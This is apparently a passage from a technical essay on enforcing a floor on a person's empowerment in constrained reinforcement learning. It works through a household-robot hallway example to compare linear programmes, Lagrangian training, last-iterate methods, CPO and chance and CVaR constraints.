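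The 1-bit figure for swapped wires assumes that the person knows about the swap or can discover it. Someone who still believes the labels gets the wrong door every time, even though the channel capacity is still 1 bit. A floor on capacity therefore protects people only to the extent that they understand what the assistant will do.

### Entropy floors and convex decision processes

A floor on the entropy of visited states behaves in the opposite way. An assistant that always stays in the kitchen has an entropy of 0 bits, and so does one that always stays in the hall. Spending half of the time in each gives 1 bit. Mixing occupancy measures never brings entropy below the average of the parts, so the occupancy measures that meet an entropy floor form a convex set.

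*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows how to solve problems of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a convex MDP, the designer minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure, and that function need not be a sum of fixed rewards. The method relies on the fact that, at each point, a well-behaved convex function equals the maximum of the linear functions that lie below it. Each linear function of the occupancy measure corresponds to an ordinary reward. In each round, one algorithm chooses a linear function and another trains a policy on the corresponding reward. The average of the policies approaches the optimum, and the error after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ if both algorithms learn well enough. The paper also extends the method to convex constraints.

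Their experiment imposed an entropy floor in Deep Sea, a test environment where an agent gets the only positive reward by taking exactly the right sequence of actions. The floor was half of the maximum possible entropy, and they estimated entropy by counting visits to each state. Impala, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly without the floor. With it, Impala did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm that estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of networks. The experiment shows that a learning system can pursue reward under a nonlinear floor, at least in a small environment. It involved no people, and the floor served to make the agent explore.

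An entropy floor would not protect a person's control, because outcomes can vary without depending on what the person does. If a new secret coin is flipped before each press, the result has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible, but the person's control is 0.

Zahavy and colleagues analyse a problem close to empowerment in DIAYN, a method that teaches an agent a set of different skills by maximising the mutual information between the chosen skill and the states it leads to. They show that minimising this mutual information is a convex MDP but maximising it is not. The same reasoning applies to a person's control if the person's action replaces the skill, and a floor on that control pushes the mutual information up, which is the non-convex direction.

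Later methods cover more general problems but keep the constraints convex. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) allow the objective to be any smooth function of the occupancy measure. When the objective is not concave, they use local methods, which improve the policy step by step and can stop at a policy that is only better than its neighbours. They argue that little is lost, since deep reinforcement learning already works that way. In their five-by-five grid demonstration, the objective was a mutual information that measured how much two policies differed in the states they visited, and the constraint was a convex limit on how far the policies could move from a starting policy. A floor on empowerment would put the mutual information in the constraint instead.

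The other methods differ mainly in what the designer has to know and in which policy the guarantee covers. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) assumes a finite environment with known dynamics, and its algorithm can also detect when no policy meets the constraints. The paper lists an entropy constraint as an example but reverses the inequality, so the printed constraint caps entropy instead of setting a minimum, and the set that satisfies it is no longer convex.

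*Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of known dynamics and handles large state spaces, but it assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin and that a planner can find the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with the data. Its guarantee covers a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random at the start of each episode. If the person does not know which policy was picked, the assistant's behaviour depends on a random choice they cannot see.

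Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, avoid mixtures by proving a guarantee for the last policy that training produces, which an assistant could use directly. They add a penalty proportional to the square of any violation and assume a finite environment, a smooth convex constraint and at least one policy that satisfies it. However, the proof depends on convexity, so it does not carry over to a floor on $\mathcal{E}(s;\pi)$.

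### Measuring options under a fixed reference assistant

The simplest repair is to measure what the person could do if a fixed reference assistant took over from the current state. Each state then has a fixed empowerment in bits, $\mathcal{E}(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the linear programme applies again. Yang and colleagues do something similar. Their definition of empowerment depends on the assistant's learned policy, but they estimate it by having every other agent, including the assistant, move at random for three steps, so the learned policy affects the estimate only through the states it brings about.

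This approach detects lasting damage. If the robot has stacked boxes that nobody can move, the person has 1 bit of empowerment whichever assistant takes over. But the approach does not account for what the actual assistant is about to do. In one of Yang and colleagues' environments, the assistant can freeze a bystander for three steps. Before any freezing happens, their procedure gives the same estimate whether the assistant will freeze the bystander at the first move or never.

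In the version of the hallway where the resident decides in the evening, the measured value depends on the reference robot's policy and not on what the real robot does. If the reference robot always keeps the hallway clear, the value is 3 bits every evening, and the real robot can stack boxes every day and still meet a 2-bit floor. If the reference robot tosses a fair coin, the value is 1.79 bits every evening, and even a robot that never stacks boxes fails that floor. A fixed reference suits assistants whose harmful effects remain visible in the state after they act.

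### Recomputing the options after each update

A designer can instead measure the person's options under the assistant's current policy, hold that measurement fixed while improving the policy, and then measure again. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a loop like this to maximise effective empowerment. Its algorithm collects experience with the current human and robot policies, updates its estimate of empowerment, adjusts the robot's policy, and repeats.

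Its estimator has two problems for a designer who wants to enforce a floor. It compares predictions of the future made with and without the person's action as an input, but both predictions also use the robot's current action. For the buttons with a new secret coin flip before each press, it would therefore give 1 bit, the value for a person who knows the wiring, when the definition gives 0. The estimate can also be off by an additive constant, which doesn't matter when maximising it but does when enforcing a floor of 2.

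The loop may not settle. In the hallway example, suppose the designer starts with a robot that never stacks and measures the resident's empowerment at 3 bits. With that number held fixed, stacking appears not to reduce empowerment, so the best policy is to stack every day. The next measurement is 1 bit, and no policy appears to meet the floor. If the designer then returns to the robot that never stacks, the cycle repeats. No policy in this example is both feasible and optimal under the measurements it produces.

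Performative reinforcement learning studies loops like this one, in which the deployed policy changes the environment it acts in. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it remains optimal in the environment it brings about. They prove that repeated optimisation reaches such a policy when the objective includes a regularising term and the environment does not respond too strongly to changes in the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sensitivity assumptions behind such results as strong. For supervised learning, *Performative Prediction* (2020) derives an exact limit on how strongly the data can react to the model before retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge.

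*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out that earlier methods based on repeated retraining aim for a stable policy, which is generally suboptimal. These results concern rewards and dynamics that depend on the policy. They plausibly extend to a floor that depends on the policy, but that would need its own proof, and the hallway example shows that a stable policy need not exist.

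Smaller updates help in the stacking example. If the robot raises its stacking probability slightly, measures again and stops when the resident's empowerment reaches 2 bits, it ends at 38.7 per cent, the best it can do. With the buttons, small updates leave it stuck at $q=0.11$. The robot also has to remeasure empowerment as its policy changes, because an update that is too large takes empowerment below the floor before the next measurement.

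### Using the worst case over the assistant's behaviour

The most cautious repair is to choose a set $\Pi$ of behaviours that the assistant may use and to credit each state only with the empowerment the person would have under the worst of them:

$$\underline{\mathcal{E}}(s)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathcal{E}(s;\pi).$$

The lower bound $\underline{\mathcal{E}}(s)$ is again a fixed number for each state. As long as the assistant keeps to $\Pi$, the person's true empowerment is at least this bound, so a policy that keeps the bound at or above the floor also keeps true empowerment there. Over a single step, finding the behaviour in $\Pi$ that leaves the person least empowered means minimising a convex function, which is easy if $\Pi$ is also convex.

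The difficulty is choosing $\Pi$. If it contains everything the robot could do, the worst case in the hallway is stacking every day, the resident gets credit for only 1 bit, and no policy passes. If the robot may stack with a probability of at most 38.7 per cent, the worst case is exactly 2 bits. This limit is linear in the occupancy measure, because it only requires that

$$\mu(s,\text{stack})\le 0.387\sum_a\mu(s,a).$$

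The linear programme then finds the best policy, with an average reward of 1.77. But the designer had to work out the right limit first. That takes one line of algebra for the hallway, but it could be very hard for a house with thousands of states.

A poor choice of $\Pi$ can also exclude good policies. In the button example, any convex set that contains both straight and swapped wiring also contains the policy of swapping on a secret fair coin flip, so the person gets credit for 0 bits. Limiting swaps to 11 per cent of presses guarantees half a bit but rules out permanent, announced swapping, which gives the person twice as much control and the assistant more reward. A designer could add permanent swapping as a separate case and solve the problem once for each convex piece, but the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of states.

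For an assistant that acts on real people, the worst-case bound may justify the lost reward because it never overstates the person's control when the model of the environment is right and the assistant keeps to $\Pi$. A fixed reference can overstate that control by 2 bits in the hallway, and so can a measurement taken before a large update. These two methods are still useful for finding promising policies, provided the designer then computes $\mathcal{E}(s;\pi)$ for the exact policy the assistant will use, including any randomness the person cannot observe.

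## What does Lagrangian training guarantee?

Solving the linear programme requires a list of every state of the house and the probability of every move between them, which nobody has for a robot that sees the house through cameras. Most constrained learning systems instead use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the minimum with a penalty for each bit of empowerment below it and adjusts the size of the penalty as training proceeds. The classical guarantees for this method cover the average of all the policies produced during training, so a single policy, including the last one, can leave the person far below the minimum.

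### A price on missing bits

Let $R(\pi)$ be the normalised discounted reward of a policy and $E(\pi)$ its normalised discounted empowerment. As in the linear programme, assume for now that each state and action has a fixed number of bits. The Lagrangian combines the two totals:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(E(\pi)-c\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per bit of shortfall below the floor. A surplus earns a credit at the same price.

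The multiplier $\lambda$ can stand in for the floor. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy meets the floor, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $R(\pi)$. If the policy misses the floor by any amount, the adversary can push $L$ towards minus infinity by increasing $\lambda$ without limit. The policy that does best against this adversary therefore has the highest reward among those that meet the floor.

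Training approximates this contest with two alternating updates. First, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm holds the price fixed and improves the policy on the combined reward $r+\lambda e$, where $e$ is the person's empowerment at that step. Then the algorithm measures the person's average empowerment and changes the price:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(c-E(\pi))\}.$$

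Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the person has fewer bits of empowerment than the floor requires and falls, though never below zero, while they have more.

### How high the price has to go

For each multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian $L$ that any policy achieves. Let $R^*$ be the highest reward of any policy that meets the empowerment minimum. $D(\lambda)$ is never below $R^*$, because the policy that earns $R^*$ has an $L$ of at least $R^*$. Strong duality means that $D(\lambda) = R^*$ for the right $\lambda$. It holds here because reward and empowerment are both linear in the occupancy measure.

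In the hallway, a robot that stacks boxes with probability $p$ earns $1+2p$ and leaves $3-2p$ bits, so with a 2-bit floor

$$L=1+2p+\lambda(1-2p),\qquad D(\lambda)=\max\{1+\lambda,\ 3-\lambda\}.$$

The lowest value of $D$ is 2, at $\lambda=1$, which matches the best reward and the exchange rate from the linear programme.

The Slater condition requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to exceed the floor by a margin $\xi>0$, and it limits how high the right price can be. At the right price $\lambda^*$, no policy scores more than $R^*$, so

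$$R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi\le R^*,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{R^*-R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this bound that does not require knowing $R^*$. In a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most $H$, so the Lagrange multiplier never has to exceed $H/\xi$, where the margin $\xi$ is also measured over the whole task.

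In the hallway, daily rewards differ by at most 2 and the Slater margin is 1 bit, so the Lagrange multiplier never needs to exceed 2. Raising the minimum to 2.9 bits shrinks the margin to 0.1 bits and raises this bound to 20, although the best multiplier is still 1. With a minimum of 3 bits, the margin is zero and the argument no longer gives a bound; every multiplier of 1 or more is equally good. If no policy can meet the minimum, the multiplier keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

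Strong duality can fail when empowerment depends on the assistant's own policy. In the version of the hallway where the resident decides in the evening, the best policy that meets the floor stacks boxes on 38.7 per cent of days and earns 1.77. The lowest value of $D$ is still 2, again at a Lagrange multiplier of 1, which leaves a gap of 0.23. At that multiplier the 38.7 per cent policy scores 1.77, while always clearing and always stacking both score 2. No multiplier makes the 38.7 per cent policy the best choice, because empowerment is convex in $p$ here, so $L$ is also convex and reaches its maximum at always clearing or always stacking. The guarantees below assume fixed bits for each state and action, and nobody has proved them for a floor that depends on the assistant's policy.

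### Why fixed weights miss the solution

With multiplier $\lambda$, a day of stacking is worth $3+\lambda$ to the robot and a day with a clear hallway is worth $1+3\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot does best by stacking every day, and if it is above 1, by never stacking. At exactly 1 all policies tie, including the one that stacks every day and leaves the person 1 bit. Adding empowerment to the reward with a fixed weight therefore cannot make the half-and-half policy the unique optimum. Tran and colleagues note more generally that maximising a fixed weighted sum is usually not equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

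A fixed weight also becomes wrong when rewards change. If the reward for stacking rises from 3 to 4 a day, the correct weight rises to 1.5, and a robot with a weight of 1 stacks every day. An adaptive multiplier would rise in response to the shortfall in empowerment.

An adaptive multiplier can have only a small practical advantage over a well-tuned fixed weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one chosen on training tasks, using the same trained network. The adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by about 1 percentage point in one environment and about 2 in two others, but it also lowered the reward in one of the three.

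### Why the policy and the price swing

Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier finds its right value in the hallway example, but not the right policy. Suppose the robot always follows the best policy for the current multiplier, which changes by 0.1 for each bit of surplus or shortfall. At 1.05, the robot clears the hallway every day, the person has a surplus of 1 bit, and the multiplier falls to 0.95. The robot then stacks every day, the multiplier returns to 1.05, and the two policies alternate forever.

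Learning algorithms usually change the policy gradually, but this makes the swings longer without stopping them. Following the gradient of $L$ with step size $\eta$ gives

$$p\leftarrow p+2\eta(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(2p-1),$$

with $p$ kept between 0 and 1. The stacking probability rises as long as the price is below 1, and the price rises as long as the robot stacks on more than half of days. When $p$ passes one half, the price is at its furthest from 1, so $p$ keeps going, much as a pendulum moves fastest at its lowest point. With both step sizes at 0.01 and a starting price of zero, the robot ends up swinging between always stacking and never stacking about once every 314 updates, while the price swings between 0.5 and 1.5.

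*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical update of the Lagrange multiplier as an integral controller, since the multiplier is the running sum of all past violations. The update reacts late, because old shortfalls keep the multiplier high until later surpluses cancel them. PID control adds two terms, one proportional to the current violation and one to its rate of change.

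In the hallway, adding 1 per bit of current shortfall to the Lagrange multiplier stops the swings at the step sizes above, and $p$ settles at one half. Adding only 0.1 per bit shrinks the swings by about half in each cycle. A setting that works well in one problem can work poorly in another. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a simulated task where a car pushes a box, PID control broke the safety limit in about 51 per cent of training episodes with one setting of the rate-of-change term and in almost 100 per cent with another.

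The paper's own method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which continuously estimates changes in cost that the controller has not accounted for and compensates for them. It also replaces the fixed cost limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and gradually tightens to the limit. The moving target avoids jumps in the Lagrange multiplier, but by design it allows constraint violations early in training.

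Recomputing the best Lagrange multiplier for each policy would not make it change more smoothly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the policy crosses the limit, even when the estimates are exact. The paper's method makes this response continuous by adding a quadratic term and giving more weight to runs with high reward after costs. Its multiplier can also rise before the average cost exceeds the limit. On a benchmark of first-person tasks, the method met the limit on average cost while earning more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings.

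Estimation error is another source of instability, which the hallway example leaves out. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* that inaccurate cost estimates early in training push the policy in bad directions, and that the multiplier then responds to costs measured under this poor policy.

### What the average over training guarantees

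The multiplier update leads directly to the classical guarantee. Each update raises the price by at least $\alpha$ times the shortfall, so adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(c-E(\pi_k)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_T}{\alpha T},$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the price after the last update. As long as the price stays bounded, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In the swinging hallway, where the price stays below about 1.5, the average shortfall after 10,000 updates is at most 0.015 bits. Yet about half of the policies along the way leave the person with less than 2 bits, some of them with only 1.

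The theory makes this result usable through a mixture policy, which is a random draw from the $T$ training policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every policy from training, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. Some customers would therefore get a robot that always stacks. Hiding the draw from the resident can also reduce their control.

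In practice, designers use the last policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, say that this gives up the theoretical guarantee for a method that is easy to implement, and that the last policy can oscillate and is sensitive to the settings. In the hallway, the resident may have 1 bit, 3 bits or something in between, depending on the update at which training stops. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* demonstrates this oscillation in an almost identical problem, with one state and two actions. The standard alternating method kept oscillating, while the paper's own method converged to the best policy without violating the constraint.

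### Guarantees for the last policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy that training ends with. Most methods with this guarantee add two terms to the Lagrangian, both with strength $\tau$. One rewards the policy for randomness, measured by entropy, and the other pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero.

The entropy term breaks the tie in the hallway. With entropy in natural units, the best stacking probability at a given price is

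$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which is exactly one half at a price of 1. In this case a fixed weight could produce the coin toss, but the designer would need to know the weight very precisely. With $\tau=0.1$, a price of 0.9 makes the robot stack on 88 per cent of days and a price of 1.1 on 12 per cent.

The added terms also shift the solution. The multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing when the shortfall equals $\tau\lambda$, which is about 0.1 bits for $\tau=0.1$. The robot then stacks on 55 per cent of days and leaves the person an average of 1.9 bits of empowerment. A designer can correct this by training with a higher target. In the hallway, a target of 2.1 bits gives exactly 2 bits.

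Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a system that has to learn how its environment works by acting in it. If the designer accepts an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in reward and in the constraint, the bound on the number of training episodes grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier analysis of this type, by Müller and colleagues, gave $\varepsilon^{-14}$. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 16,384. The lower limit for any method is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which means that halving the error multiplies the limit by 4.

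The improvement comes mainly from the limit on the Lagrange multiplier. In the earlier proof, greater accuracy required a higher limit and a much smaller $\tau$, proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which slows learning. Tran and colleagues keep the limit fixed at a value that depends on the Slater margin, so $\tau$ can be proportional to $\varepsilon$. Halving the margin also multiplies the bound by 64.

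The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate applies to problems with finitely many states and a policy that can represent every update exactly. Tran and colleagues extend the guarantee to large state spaces, adding an error term for what the policy cannot represent, but they leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work. In their experiment on a small artificial problem with a known solution, the regularised method oscillated much less than the ordinary one.

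Two other results from 2026 count how many times the algorithm computes a policy gradient, the direction in which to improve the policy. Those counts exclude the episodes needed to estimate each gradient, so they are not comparable with the episode counts.

| Method | What the rate counts | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised learning from experience (Tran and colleagues) | Episodes | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Finitely many states, a Slater margin, exact policy updates |
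| Regularised updates (*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*) | Gradient computations | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | Finitely many states, an accurate solution of the first subproblem |
| Quadratic penalty (*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*) | Gradient computations | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Finitely many states, training that can start in any of them |

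The requirement that training can start in any state is hard to meet outside a simulator. For the household robot, it would mean starting some runs with the back door already blocked. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* removes this requirement. It also shows that updating the policy more than once per update of the Lagrange multiplier speeds up convergence. With $K$ policy updates, the rate is $\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$, which is $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ for $K=2$ and approaches $\varepsilon^{-2}$ as $K$ grows.

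The augmented Lagrangian method takes a different approach. Instead of rewarding randomness, it adds a quadratic penalty:

$$L_\beta(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(\max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta(c-E(\pi))\}^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

At first the penalty grows faster than the shortfall, so it can balance the steady gain from stacking at an intermediate point. In the hallway with $\beta=1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the best first-round policy stacks every day. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, and the next policies stack on 75, 62.5 and 56.25 per cent of days. The shortfall halves in each round and the swings disappear, but all of these policies are still below the floor.

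The quadratic penalty also helps when the resident decides in the evening. With $\beta=1$ and a Lagrange multiplier of about 1.03, the best policy is to stack on 38.7 per cent of days. Without the quadratic penalty, no multiplier makes that policy the best one. This calculation covers only one small example. The published proof relies on constraints that are linear in the occupancy measure, so it does not show that the method would find such a policy in general.

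Lu and colleagues also tested the augmented Lagrangian with neural networks on simulated robots. They report that it performed about as well as two established methods, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier and Constrained Policy Optimization. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

### Limiting the damage of each update

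*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), usually shortened to CPO, aims to keep every policy close to the limit during training. At each update it predicts how a candidate policy would affect the constraint, and it considers only small changes, for which the prediction should be reasonably accurate. *TRC* (2023) writes out the update problem, which for a floor on empowerment becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi'}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A_r(s,a)\Big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & E(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A_e(s,a)\Big]\ge c,\\ & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

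The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy $\pi$, and $A_e(s,a)$ is the extra empowerment. The last line limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies to $\delta$.

This works well in the hallway. With $\delta=0.01$, a robot that starts by stacking on 1 per cent of days reaches the coin toss in about ten updates and stays there. Its average never falls below 2 bits, because nothing carries over from day to day and the prediction is exact.

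In other environments the new policy visits different states from the old one, so the prediction can be wrong. CPO's theory limits the resulting error:

$$E(\pi')\ \ge\ c-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_e,$$

where $\alpha_e$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is very loose for patient systems. Starting from the coin toss, $\delta=0.01$ allows $p$ to change by about 0.07, which makes $\alpha_e$ about 0.14 bits. The permitted shortfall is then about 0.18 bits with $\gamma=0.9$ and about 2 bits with $\gamma=0.99$. The second figure is no guarantee at all, since the person in the hallway can never be more than 1 bit below the floor.

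*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) confirms that such bounds loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the permitted change shrinks too. It adds that they don't account for errors in estimating the advantages and expected costs from sampled runs. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the update with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps too small to be useful. The version people run instead uses linear approximations of the objective and constraint and a quadratic approximation of the distance limit, as *TRC* explains.

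These approximations can produce an update that breaks the constraint. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a related algorithm that addresses this in two ways. When no permitted change would meet the constraint, the algorithm makes an update aimed only at reducing the violation. It also checks each update and shortens the step if necessary.

A linear prediction based on the exact slope never overstates the person's empowerment when empowerment is a convex function of the assistant's policy, as it is over a single step. The tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so an update that meets the predicted floor also meets the true one. This follows from the convexity of channel capacity but has not appeared as a result about CPO. The method could still get stuck, as it would with the swapped buttons, where policies that break the floor lie between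 the current policy and better ones.

### Violations in training and deployment

None of the multiplier methods guarantees that a particular policy during training will meet the floor, and in experiments many policies violate comparable limits. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. In the RacecarGoal task, a race car has to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. The table gives averages over five training runs with PPO and with TRPO, a similar algorithm that explicitly limits the size of each update.

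| Multiplier | PPO: episodes over the limit | PPO: average cost | TRPO: episodes over the limit | TRPO: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 81% | 54.2 | 64% | 43.7 |
| PID | 72% | 49.0 | 49% | 30.9 |
| ADRC | 47% | 30.1 | 34% | 22.0 |

For PPO, the violation rate had a standard deviation of 19 to 25 percentage points across runs, so the difference between the classical multiplier and PID is not very informative. On RacecarPush, where a car has to push a box, PID broke the limit in 71 per cent of episodes, compared with 58 per cent for the classical multiplier. ADRC's advantage was more consistent with PPO and TRPO than with the other two algorithms in the study. On a task where a car has to press the right button, the other two algorithms broke the limit in about 99 per cent of episodes with all three multipliers.

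These results are a strong reason not to train a robot with a multiplier in an occupied house. In a simulator, only the final policy matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the final policies from PID and ADRC on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, which had to stay under a speed limit. The policies broke the limit in 28 to 38 per cent of episodes with PID and in 11 to 25 per cent with ADRC.

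Seven of those eight policies had an average cost below 25, which satisfies the constraint in a CMDP, but they still exceeded the limit in at least a tenth of episodes. The eighth, trained with PPO and PID on Hopper, averaged 48. Zhang and colleagues also ran one final policy per method for 5,000 steps on a task where a car drives in a circle between two walls. The car was in an unsafe position for 496 steps with the classical multiplier, 320 with PID and 132 with ADRC.

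For a small problem where the person's empowerment in bits is known in every state, a designer can therefore prove that average empowerment under the deployed policy will be within a chosen error of the floor. For a neural network, the designer has to freeze the policy and measure the person's average empowerment before using it. Training with a target slightly above the floor can make up for a small shortfall in that average. It doesn't guarantee that empowerment will meet the floor on any particular day because, as Cheng and colleagues note, multiplier methods of this kind enforce safety only in expectation.

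## What do chance and risk constraints add?

An average floor of 2 bits lets the hallway robot leave the resident with 1 bit on half of all days, while a strict floor forbids even one such day. Chance and risk constraints lie between the two. A chance constraint limits how often the person's empowerment may fall below the floor, and a risk constraint also limits how far.

### One day and a whole month

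A chance constraint on one step limits the probability of a breach at that step:

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{E}(s_t)<c\big)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }t.$$

Bloor and colleagues use constraints of this form for chemical plants, for example to keep a temperature below a critical value with high probability. With $\delta=0.1$, the constraint allows the hallway robot up to a 10 per cent chance of blocking the hallway on any given day.

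A joint chance constraint covers a whole trajectory. It limits the probability of any breach between the first step and the last:

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c\ \text{ for all } t\le T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

These requirements differ greatly even with the same $\delta$. If the robot blocks the hallway with 10 per cent probability each day, independently across days, the chance of a 30-day month without a breach is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. To keep 90 per cent of months free of breaches, the robot could block the hallway on only about 0.35 per cent of days.

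If breaches on different days are not independent, we can infer very little about a month from the daily limit. A robot that blocks the hallway every tenth day, starting on a random day among the first ten, has a 10 per cent chance of a breach on any given date, but every month contains breaches. A robot that permanently blocks the hallway for a random 10 per cent of residents also meets the daily limit, and the other 90 per cent never have a breach.

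A joint constraint has a different weakness, which is that breaches after the first in a month don't count. The best policy under a 10 per cent monthly limit is therefore to block the hallway every day in one month out of ten. This earns an average reward of 1.2, the same as blocking the hallway on a random 10 per cent of days.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. The robot sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route. When only the cost of safe runs is counted, the average cost of a successful delivery falls from 21.8 to 19.7. The equivalent change in the hallway would be to ignore any reward earned in a month with a breach, and the robot would then never block the hallway. Schmid and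 colleagues propose counting only safe runs when failures are irreversible, as with crashes, whereas a reversible violation, such as letting a building get a few degrees too warm, brings real savings.

### How bad the worst days are

A chance constraint does not limit the size of a breach. Suppose the robot can also fill the kitchen with boxes, which leaves the resident only one place to be (0 bits) and earns a reward of 3.5. Under the 10 per cent daily limit, the robot does this on 10 per cent of days and averages 1.25, compared with 1.2 if it blocks only the hallway on those days.

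Lower-tail conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of a breach into account. It is the average empowerment over the worst given fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $X$ is the person's empowerment on a randomly chosen day, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-X,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the boundary between the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes and the rest. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that CVaR equals the ordinary average at $\alpha=1$ and the worst possible outcome at $\alpha=0$. A CVaR floor therefore includes the average floor and the strict floor as its two extremes.

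A CVaR floor of $c$ at level $\alpha$ also keeps the breach probability below $\alpha$. If empowerment fell below $c$ with probability $\alpha$ or more, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes would all lie below $c$, so their average would too, and the policy would fail the CVaR floor. The converse is false because a few very bad days can pull the average of the tail below $c$ even when the breach probability is below $\alpha$.

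In the hallway, let $p$ be the share of days on which the robot stacks boxes, and set $\alpha=0.1$. If $p$ is at most 0.1, the worst tenth of days consists of all the blocked days plus enough clear days to make up the tenth. Its average is

$$\frac{1\cdot p+3\,(0.1-p)}{0.1}=3-20p,$$

which is at least 2 bits when $p\le0.05$. The robot's average reward is $1+2p$, so the best reward is 1.1.

| Floor of 2 bits applies to | Largest share of blocked days | Average reward | Average empowerment |
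|---|---|---|---|
| The average over days | 50% | 2 | 2 bits |
| All but 10% of days | 10% | 1.2 | 2.8 bits |
| The average of the worst 10% of days | 5% | 1.1 | 2.9 bits |
| Every day | 0% | 1 | 3 bits |

The CVaR floor also changes what the robot does about the kitchen, because it lets the robot fill the kitchen on only 3.3 per cent of days. That would earn a reward of 1.08, and the robot earns more by blocking only the hallway.

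These solutions assume that the resident can look at the hallway before deciding where to go. If the resident must decide the evening before and the robot stacks with the same probability every day, empowerment is the same every evening. Chance and CVaR floors then allow the same stacking probability as a strict floor, 38.7 per cent.

### Worst days or worst months

Many risk constraints apply to the total over a run rather than to single days, which can remove most of their protection. If the hallway robot stacks on alternate days, every 30-day month averages 2 bits. The worst 10 per cent of months are no worse than the others, so the policy meets a CVaR floor on monthly averages and earns the full reward of 2. A risk constraint on the total stops lucky months from offsetting unlucky ones, but good days can still offset bad ones within a month.

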